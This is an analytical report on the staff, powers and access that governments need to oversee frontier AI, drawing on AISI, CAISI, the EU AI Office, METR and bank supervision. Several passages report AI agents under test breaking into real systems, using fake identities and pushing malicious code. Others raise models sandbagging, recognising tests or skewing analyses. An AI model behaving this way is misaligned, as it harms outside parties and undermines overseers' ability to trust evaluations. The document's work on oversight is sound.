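# The State Capacity Needed to Oversee Frontier AI

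## What overseeing frontier AI involves, and how policy capacity is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, together with the systems that companies build on them. A small number of companies, usually called developers, train these models. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies for oversight, which involves learning what the models can do, judging whether the risks are acceptable and, in some places, making developers change what they do. How well a government does this depends on its staff, money and legal powers, and on support from politicians and the public. Scholars of public administration call that combination policy capacity.

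Oversight involves six tasks. A public body has to obtain information, and for frontier AI its staff need to try the model themselves, ideally before release (known as pre-deployment access), and see internal records of training and testing, as well as read what the developer publishes. They have to test the model through model evaluations, which are structured trials of what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They also have to judge the developer's safety claim, which is its statement, with evidence, that the risk from a model is acceptable. Somebody with authority then has to decide whether to let a release go ahead, attach conditions or ask for a delay. Because a developer could otherwise ignore that decision, the government also needs some means to enforce it and to check months later that the developer did what it promised.

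Models can also go wrong after release, and a government then has to receive incident reports, find out what happened and limit the damage. British ministers warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments plan for. Finally, an overseer has to keep its mandate, budget, access and legal footing when ministers change and when firms whose products it might delay put pressure on it.

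A failure at one task limits what the others can achieve. For example, even an excellent testing team has no time to change anything if it receives the model the day before launch.

### Why frontier AI is hard to oversee

Garance Burke of the Associated Press compares AI with car safety in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is useful because it shows how little of this approach carries over to AI. Crash testing works because the agency can buy the car, knows what a car is for, and can expect next year's cars to crash in much the same way as this year's.

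Frontier models come from a handful of companies, so an overseer has few cases to learn from and depends heavily on its relationship with each company. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The request interrupted British access for 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

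Developers also know far more than anyone else about how they trained a model, what went wrong in internal tests and which safeguards they chose to leave out. Outsiders with access to the finished model can test its behaviour, but they cannot infer its history from that. The British government hopes that AI verification, which covers methods for checking claims about how a system was built and tested, will help. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office still called this an emerging field and promised details of its support in the coming months.

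Oversight also has to be fast, because developers replace their models every few months and test results soon go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A government that finds a dangerous hacking skill in a closed model may therefore have about half a year to prepare before the same skill is available to everyone.

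The last difficulty is that frontier models have no fixed purpose. A drug regulator approves a medicine for a named condition and can ask for trials on patients who have it. A general-purpose model can be used to write software, answer medical questions and argue about politics, and users find uses that its developer never tried. The AI Security Institute has studied both hacking and persuasion, and a reassuring result on one is not evidence of safety on the other. The knowledge needed to judge such a model is spread over health, defence, finance and other parts of government, few of which employ people who understand AI.

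### The public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government held an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Ministers created it inside a government department, without an Act of Parliament. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill; only legislation could change that. On 22 July 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government announced that it would move responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, and divide up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In October AISI's website still described it as a directorate of the science department, but the Cabinet Office was already handling its affairs and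 in September had published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American counterpart has had three names. The Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In a statement dated 3 June, the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and said that it would stay within NIST. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super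 Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits an executive order of 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as reported in Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

CAISI cannot compel anyone. Leading developers agreed voluntarily under President Biden to share details of their models with the centre. Its legal position is also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, which implies that it had no statute of its own at that point. A commerce secretary who can rename and redirect the centre by announcement could presumably close it the same way.

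The EU AI Office has a much firmer legal basis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office within its own services by a decision of January 2024. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, came into force that August. Under the Act, the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models and entrusts this work to the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers, so the office has had them for only four months.

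Other countries have mostly followed the British pattern. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten that have set up similar organisations, often with UK help. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within an existing government technology agency. France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025 as a partnership of existing public bodies, without creating a new legal entity. These institutes do research, build tests and compare methods with one another. They generally do not regulate, and developers are not legally required to work with them.

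### Nine kinds of policy capacity

These bodies differ in too many ways for a simple ranking to be useful. AISI has a strong reputation for testing but no powers of compulsion, while the AI Office has such powers but little record of using them. The policy capacity framework, which Wu, Ramesh and Howlett published in 2015 and restated in 2018, can describe such differences. *Policy Capacity* (2018) defines policy capacity as the skills and resources that governments bring to policy-making, and sorts the skills into three types. Analytical capacity is the ability to find out what is true and judge what follows from it. Operational capacity is the ability to organise people, money, powers and procedures so that decisions take effect. Political capacity is the ability to win and keep the support and legitimacy that action requires.

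Each type of skill needs resources at three levels: individual people, an organisation such as an agency, and the wider system of government and society. Three skills at three levels make nine cells. The descriptions in the table follow an earlier version of the scheme in Howlett and Ramesh's *The Achilles Heel of Governance* (2014), which uses "managerial" where the later version uses "operational".

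| Kind of capacity | What it covers | Example from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual analytical | Officials' knowledge of the subject and of methods of analysis | A tester who can tell a dangerous skill in a model from a flaw in the test |
| Organisational analytical | How an agency stores information and shares it with others | Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, which several other national institutes use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri |
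| Systemic analytical | The universities, training and sources of knowledge a society has | The groups that have grown up around AISI, such as the evaluation firm Apollo Research and the think tank GovAI |
| Individual operational | Managers' skill in planning, staffing, budgeting and negotiation | A team leader who can replan a round of tests when a developer moves its launch date |
| Organisational operational | An agency's money and staff, and its coordination with other agencies | Joint work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents with AI agents |
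| Systemic operational | The rule of law, fair adjudication, and civil service careers that reward competence | A developer's right to challenge an EU fine before the Court of Justice |
| Individual political | Officials' sense of what ministers, firms and the public want and will accept | Jade Leung, who until the end of September 2026 was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI |
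| Organisational political | Politicians' support for an agency, and trust between the agency and other bodies | The decision to move AISI to the Cabinet Office, closer to the Prime Minister |
| Systemic political | Public trust in government, a tax system that can pay for programmes, and access to information | Whether people believe an official verdict that a model is safe enough to release |

The framework covers carrying out and evaluating policy as well as choosing it. Howlett and Ramesh argued for this wider definition over an earlier one by Martin Painter and Jon Pierre, which covered only the ability to make intelligent collective choices. The wider definition is the right one for frontier AI, since enforcement and incident response both happen after a policy is chosen.

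Wu and colleagues claim that policy failures often result from uneven attention to the nine cells. They argue that governments tend to build up one or two kinds of capacity and are then held back by one they neglected. This could happen with AISI, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release but cannot order developers to fix them. If ministers responded to a serious failure by hiring more testers, they would add to the cell where AISI is already strongest. A government with plenty of powers but few experts would have the opposite problem. Howlett and Ramesh doubt that buying in analysis would solve it, because writing a consultant's brief, assessing the result and putting it into practice all take considerable technical skill.

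The claim is plausible but nearly impossible to refute, because after almost any failure an investigator can find a weakness in one of nine broad categories. Testing it properly would require rating many agencies on all nine categories in advance, then checking whether the lopsided agencies failed more often than better-balanced ones with similar resources.

In the same 2014 paper, a version of which appeared in a journal as *Achilles' heels of governance* (2016), Howlett and Ramesh argue that every way of governing has one kind of capacity it cannot do without. A shortage of that capacity, which they call a critical capacity deficit, will stop it performing as expected even if its other capacities are adequate. In legal governance, one of four ways they distinguish, the state makes rules and enforces them through the courts. This depends on operational capacity at the system level, meaning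 clear lines of responsibility and a civil service that can recruit and keep leaders. Market governance leaves provision to competing firms under regulators, who need individual analysts able to follow complicated technical and financial questions. Corporatist governance works through plans that the state agrees with large organised interests, and it depends on political support and coordination at the level of the organisation.

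Network governance rests on voluntary collaboration between public and private bodies. It most needs managerial skill, because nobody is clearly in charge and governments cannot decree the trust and routines that make a network function, which take a long time to develop. AISI's and CAISI's dealings with developers look most like this fourth type, while the EU has chosen something close to legal governance. If Howlett and Ramesh are right, the UK and the EU should worry about different shortages of capacity. Their 2014 paper draws its pairings of governance types with critical skills from earlier literature on fields such as health care and welfare services, and presents them as hypotheses without testing them.

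### How policy capacity differs from state capacity

State capacity is the older and wider idea. The Public Policy Forum (2024), a Canadian think tank, defines it as a government's ability to raise taxes, maintain order and provide public goods. In an influential 1984 account, the sociologist Michael Mann described a state's "infrastructural power" as its ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Researchers who study state capacity usually want to explain why some countries grow rich or stay peaceful and others do not. They use measures such as tax revenue as a share of national income.

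Policy capacity is the skills and resources needed to make policy and carry it out, and it can vary widely within one state. The United States has ample state capacity by any usual measure, yet ABC News describes the division that tests frontier models as "tiny". The Public Policy Forum notes that state capacity does not depend on the size of government. The same is presumably true of an AI agency, where a hundred good engineers may matter more than a thousand generalists.

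State capacity and policy capacity overlap at the systemic level. Howlett and Ramesh count the rule of law and an adequate fiscal system among their nine components of policy capacity, and both are textbook elements of state capacity. So a government partly inherits its policy capacity. AISI can train its testers, but it cannot on its own produce trusted courts or a public that believes officials. A rich country with working courts already has much of the systemic level in place, so its shortages are more likely to be at the level of individuals and agencies.

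### Measuring it

Researchers have only rough ways to measure policy capacity. They can count inputs such as staff and money, or they can survey officials. Howlett and Ramesh cite a survey in which American city and county managers named communication, leadership and teamwork among the skills that matter most in local government. The survey shows what managers value, but not whether they had those skills or whether towns with better communicators were better run. Researchers can also measure results, but Francis Fukuyama warned in *What Is Governance?* (2013) that outcomes such as health depend on much besides government. This problem is worse for frontier AI, where the aim is to prevent rare and severe harm. A year without a disaster might mean that oversight worked, or that the models were not yet dangerous.

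A more promising method is to ask what officials can do in a given relationship. Gila Menahem and Rebeca Stein, whose 2013 study Howlett and Ramesh reproduce in part, sorted networks that deliver welfare services in Israeli towns into low, medium and high capacity. Their criteria included whether officials could select their partners, whether they set the goals and scope of the work, and whether their professional judgement prevailed over private partners' preferences. These questions apply quite well to AI. An institute that tests only the models a developer agrees to share, for as long as the developer allows, would score poorly on setting the scope even if its staff were very able.

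The framework has drawn criticism, including from its own creators. Wu and colleagues concede that scholars disagree considerably about the definition of policy capacity and have made few systematic efforts to measure it. *Mapping scientific research on policy capacity* also found that researchers use "state capacity", "administrative capacity", "governance capacity" and "bureaucratic capacity" for overlapping ideas. *Policy capacity and governance* lists whether governance capacity and policy capacity are different things as an open question. If two researchers define policy capacity differently, their findings about two agencies can't be compared.

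The cells also overlap badly, as the 2014 version shows. Communication skills appear in all three individual cells, and communication between agencies counts as both an operational and a political resource. Howlett and Ramesh place managerial expertise, the capacity they call critical for networks, at the individual level in one table and at the organisational level in another. A reader asking whether CAISSI's weakness lay in its people or its organisation would therefore get two answers. It seems best to use the nine cells as a checklist for noticing omissions, such as courts or ministers, and not to add them up into a score.

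A harder objection is that the framework does not define sufficient capacity. Howlett and Ramesh allow that strength in some cells can make up for weakness in one or a few others, but they do not specify how much strength is needed to do so, or how much capacity each cell requires. Comparing countries does not provide a standard either. CAISSI receives about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, but both could have too little. Any threshold has to come from the oversight tasks themselves. If a sound evaluation takes three weeks and developers hand over a model one week before launch, the capacity is insufficient, whatever the size of the agency.

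## Getting access to models and to developers' information

How much access an overseer needs depends on what it is trying to find out. Testing a finished model cannot uncover the model's history, so an overseer that wants to know what the developer knew needs access to the developer's records or staff. Access to models ranges from an ordinary customer account to use of models that never leave the company.

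### What each kind of access can show

The simplest kind of access is through the public interface, meaning the chat website or the programming interface that paying customers use. Testers need no permission to use it, and it is the right place to learn what ordinary users can get out of a model today. But the model has already been released by then, and when it refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer. Early access gives testers the same view before release, while the developer can still fix problems. However, the developer may keep changing the model after the test, so the released version might not be the one that was tested.

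When a model fails a dangerous task, testers need a version without safeguards to tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards worked. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, which are separate programs that block such requests. Testing without these safeguards shows roughly what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way around its protections. AISI had this kind of access in mid-2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on hacking tasks with the usual cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers also need the protected version, to measure how well the safeguards hold.

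Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers usually show customers only part of it or a summary. The full text can reveal that a model suspected it was being tested or failed a task on purpose. Logs of everyday work show how models behave outside tests. Neither is a complete record, and written reasoning can leave out what actually drove the answer. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR, a non-profit evaluation group in Berkeley, California, see the reasoning of internal models for a report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside an AI company. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

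The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. An overseer that holds them can run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot watch the tests or change the model halfway through. It can also examine the model's computations, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous skill comes back. However, the weights do not show how the developer made them. They are also what a foreign intelligence service would most like to steal, and running them takes a lot of computing power.

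An overseer can learn from documents what the developer knew and what it decided. METR (2026) read Anthropic's February 2026 risk report along with extra non-public material, and noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model. This is probably typical, since documents are much more useful for finding holes in an argument than for checking whether its conclusion is true.

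Overseers can interview staff to learn what nobody wrote down, and they often find out which document to request next. But employees may hold back, because the company usually knows who is talking and they have their careers and shares to think about.

Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to access. Pre-release testing is scheduled back from a launch date, which these models may not have. They matter because they are often the company's strongest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could attribute its recent progress to a single jump. He notes that including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and makes that explanation untenable.

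### Access by goodwill, and how Britain lost it

The British and American testing bodies rely on developers to grant them access voluntarily. CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it updated them and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Voluntary access has advantages. AISI did not need a statute to obtain a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards. A company that trusts a testing team may also explain things that a legal demand would not have covered.

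The events of September 2026 showed the weakness of voluntary testing, which came under a kind of pressure that few discussions of it had considered. The federal government had been tightening its control over new models for months. In June, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

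On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic gave the model to American organisations for testing but not to AISI, and that this was the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

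The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

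Access came back on 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and wrote that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports. AISI had gone without at least one important model for almost six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

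A British law compelling developers to share their models would help when a company is reluctant, but it would have helped less in September, when the obstacle was another government. Washington had shown in June that it could use export controls to stop foreigners using a model, and no British statute can cancel an American export ban. A company caught between the two governments would probably obey the one that controls its headquarters, its staff and most of its computers. A British law would still have made the White House's request politically harder, since officials would have been asking a company to break an ally's law instead of a promise. If the Telegraph is right, a minister with enough standing in Washington restored access by arguing for it. In the terms of the policy capacity framework, Britain made up for a missing operational power with political capacity.

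### Access by law in the European Union

The EU has chosen to compel access, using powers in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to try to get the information without a formal demand.

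Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so when the documents it obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses faces the same fines as one that breaks the Act's main obligations.

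On paper this covers most of the kinds of access described above, and "further appropriate technical means" could plausibly include model weights or versions without safeguards. The articles do not mention interviews with staff. The Act also does not require developers to submit a model for testing before release, so the Commission still depends partly on their cooperation if it wants to test early. The Act is less clear about models used only inside a company, and developers could dispute whether the obligations apply to them. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts models that serve purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

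Four months in, the AI Office has little record of using these powers. The document requests, dialogue and consultation that precede an evaluation can easily take longer than the few months between one model and its replacement. The procedure is worth having because it protects companies from arbitrary demands, but the delay means Article 92 will be most useful for questions that outlast any single model, such as whether a developer's testing practices are sound.

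### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR, which is neither a regulator nor a government institute, has carried out the fullest outside examination of a frontier developer so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

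METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

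METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said the details could help other developers speed up. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the topics it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

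The public and private versions of a developer's report can differ enough to change a reader's mind. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, Brinsa reports. Both versions can be accurate, but a minister who read only the public one would have misjudged how close the company was to a factor of two.

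A state body with legal powers could have done more than METR. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, and METR had no power to require it. A state body could also have asked OpenAI and Google for equivalent internal data, which might have shown which explanation of the 1.4 figure was right. It could have shown ministers the redacted evidence. It would also have had less reason to worry about offending companies, whereas METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to them.

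Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December, declining to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Members of Parliament therefore know no more than the public about a subject that Anthropic itself describes as serious.

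Public powers would have added only a limited amount. A government would have to protect the same secrets, so the public might have learned no more than it did from METR. Companies also have reason to be more guarded with a body that can fine them, and the interviews depended on researchers being willing to describe half-formed views to people who understood them. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could obtain the documents once, but it would not help much with ongoing oversight, because the company's strongest model may have changed by the time the legal process ends.

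### How bank examiners do it

In the United States, federal law gives bank examiners a standing right to go through all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. It requires a full on-site examination at least once every twelve months, with a longer interval for small, healthy banks. What the examiners write and collect becomes confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the supervisor, and a bank may not publish it without permission. This reverses the arrangement at Anthropic, where the company controlled what the evaluator could publish. Congress has also provided that a bank can give its supervisor documents protected by lawyer-client privilege without losing that privilege against anyone else, which removes an obvious excuse for refusing.

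For decades, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have stationed teams of examiners inside the largest banks all year round. These resident examiners attend meetings, read internal reports as they appear and get to know the people who run each line of business.

The effect of extra supervision on banks' safety is hard to measure, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts. Records of working hours show that supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district than those banks' size and riskiness would explain. The paper matches banks that are among the five largest in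 their district with very similar banks that rank lower in districts with larger banks. The banks that received more attention held loans that were less risky, had less volatile results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

Matching cannot rule out an unmeasured difference between the banks, but a second study supports the same conclusion. In 1983, a regional supervisor of savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost much of its examining staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions it supervised then took more risk. Both studies measure the effect of examiners' time in a system where every examiner already had full legal access and supervisors could order changes. They are decent evidence that a government with access should employ enough examiners to use it, but they cannot show what access achieves when the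 supervisor, like AISI, has no power to act on what it finds.

The main argument against resident examiners is that they grow too close to the bank. They work in its building, depend on its staff for information and may hope to work there one day. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed supervision for the New York Fed after the financial crisis and found examiners who were reluctant to challenge the banks. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. A panel of foreign supervisors that reviewed the OCC in 2013 suggested that the agency reconsider keeping so many examiners on site. Defenders reply that an examiner who visits once a year sees what the bank has prepared. Supervisors usually accept some of this risk and try to limit it by rotating examiners between banks, having colleagues elsewhere review their conclusions,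 and barring senior examiners from joining a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave.

Some proposals, including the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies in much the same way. The case for this is stronger than in banking in one respect, because models used only inside a company are almost invisible from outside. But the risk of evaluators growing too close to the company would also be greater, because there are only a handful of developers to rotate between and they pay far more than any government. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. Evaluators might also end up analysing a developer's data with the developer's own models, as METR largely did. Those models might skew the results in their own favour,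 a problem bank examiners don't have with their software.

### Holding access safely

A government that obtains weights or training records creates another place from which they can be stolen. Developers' own security is not very strong either. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. The risk of theft is a good reason to examine sensitive material where it is already held. An evaluator who runs tests on the developer's machines, or reads documents in a locked room at its offices, creates no new copy, but the company can see what the evaluator does. For tests that the developer must not observe, or work on secret material such as weapons design, the state needs its own secure computing facility, isolated from the internet.

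An incident at AISI shows why models need to be isolated during testing. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identity. The institute then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise and found ten in which an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, and it accepted that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It found no evidence of real-world harm. Internet access was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic. Models without safeguards are more useful for testing but more dangerous to run carelessly, so a government that asks for them needs a containment team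 as good as its testing team.

The people given access also need vetting. Security clearance can take months and generally favours citizens with a long record of residence, while many of the researchers who understand these models are foreigners. A British clearance may also not reassure US officials. However, the two countries have shared secret intelligence for decades, relying on each other's vetting, which sets a precedent for a similar agreement on unreleased models. Such an agreement might also address the security concern behind the September request better than a minister's phone calls.

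Companies want to know what happens if an official leaks their information. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority. Offenders can go to prison and must be removed from their jobs. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. In Britain, a statute makes it an offence for financial regulators to improperly disclose firms' confidential information. AISI has no founding Act and so no such provision of its own, which means a developer that shows it a trade secret has to rely on a contract and the general law that governs civil servants.

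## Testing models and judging developers' safety claims

An overseer with access to a model still has to work out whether it is dangerous, either by running its own tests or by examining the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable. These jobs call for different people. A tester has to set hard problems and draw out the model's best performance. Someone reviewing a safety claim has to follow a long argument, identify the steps it depends on and notice what the developer left out. AISI became known for its testing, while METR has published some of the most detailed reviews of developers' arguments.

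### An evaluation from start to finish

Evaluators start by choosing a risk. The AI Security Institute prioritizes dangers that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and those that the most advanced models make much worse. Its list includes hacking, chemical and biological weapons, criminal misuse and systems that act on their own. At this stage an agency needs people who know the field, such as microbiologists or intelligence analysts, to write a threat model, which describes who would use the AI model, for which part of a plan, and what stops them today. A threat model fails when it leaves out a plausible route to harm. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before it automated research completely.

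The evaluators then build tasks that stand in for the harm. To test hacking, they might set up a small network of computers with a hidden weakness and tell the model to steal a file. This takes software engineers as well as professional hackers. Good tools save them a lot of repeated work. *Inspect*, the AI Security Institute's open-source framework, divides a test into a dataset of problems, "solvers" that put each problem to the model and let it use tools over many turns, and "scorers" that mark the result. A scorer can be a simple check for the stolen file, or a second model that grades a written answer. Because every test has the same structure, another institute can repeat it on a different model. The AI Security Institute also publishes ready-made tests for Inspect, partly because organisations that run evaluations lack shared standards of measurement. In June 2026 it announced a guide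 to its own working methods in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

Test tasks are most often flawed because they are too easy. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability. A badly built task can also cause damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

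A model's first attempt usually understates its ability, so evaluators next try to draw out the most it can do, which they call elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, provide tools such as a code editor, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model further on similar problems. An agency needs experienced machine learning engineers for this, and they need time, but in practice they get little. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days. When a model scores badly, evaluators can't be sure whether it lacks the skill or they stopped too early. A model might also fail on purpose, or behave well because it has noticed the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests because of better training or because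 they recognised that they were being tested.

A success rate of 60 per cent means little without a comparison. Evaluators can pay skilled people to attempt the same tasks and record how long they take, or they can run an older model whose effects on the world are known. AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a human would need, from apprentice to expert. Human baselines become expensive as models improve, because when a task takes an expert a month, evaluators must pay each person who tries it for a month's work. An older model is much cheaper to run, but the comparison shows only that the new model is better, not whether either is dangerous. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

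Turning a score into a judgement about harm is the least standardised step. Suppose the model steals the file in six attempts out of ten. That score may overstate the danger, because real networks have staff who notice intruders, or understate it, because a real attacker can try thousands of networks and needs to succeed only once. Evaluators need security officials who know how attacks happen, and they need to say how much of their answer is judgement. METR did this in June. It had failed to find the limit of Mythos 5's abilities, so it looked at the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information.

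By September, METR was relying mainly on information from the developer. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 used scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, supplemented by a few of METR's own tests. Anthropic could also edit the text before METR signed off on it. An evaluation like this is already partly a review of the developer's claims.

### What AISI found

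AISI has found that models' hacking skill is improving faster. It measures this skill by the length of task a model can finish alone, expressed as the time a human expert would need. That length had been doubling about every eight months. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. This raises yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to more than five. If test builders' hardest tasks are four times as long as the best model can manage, models will catch up in 16 months at the slower rate, but in ten months if the length doubles every five.

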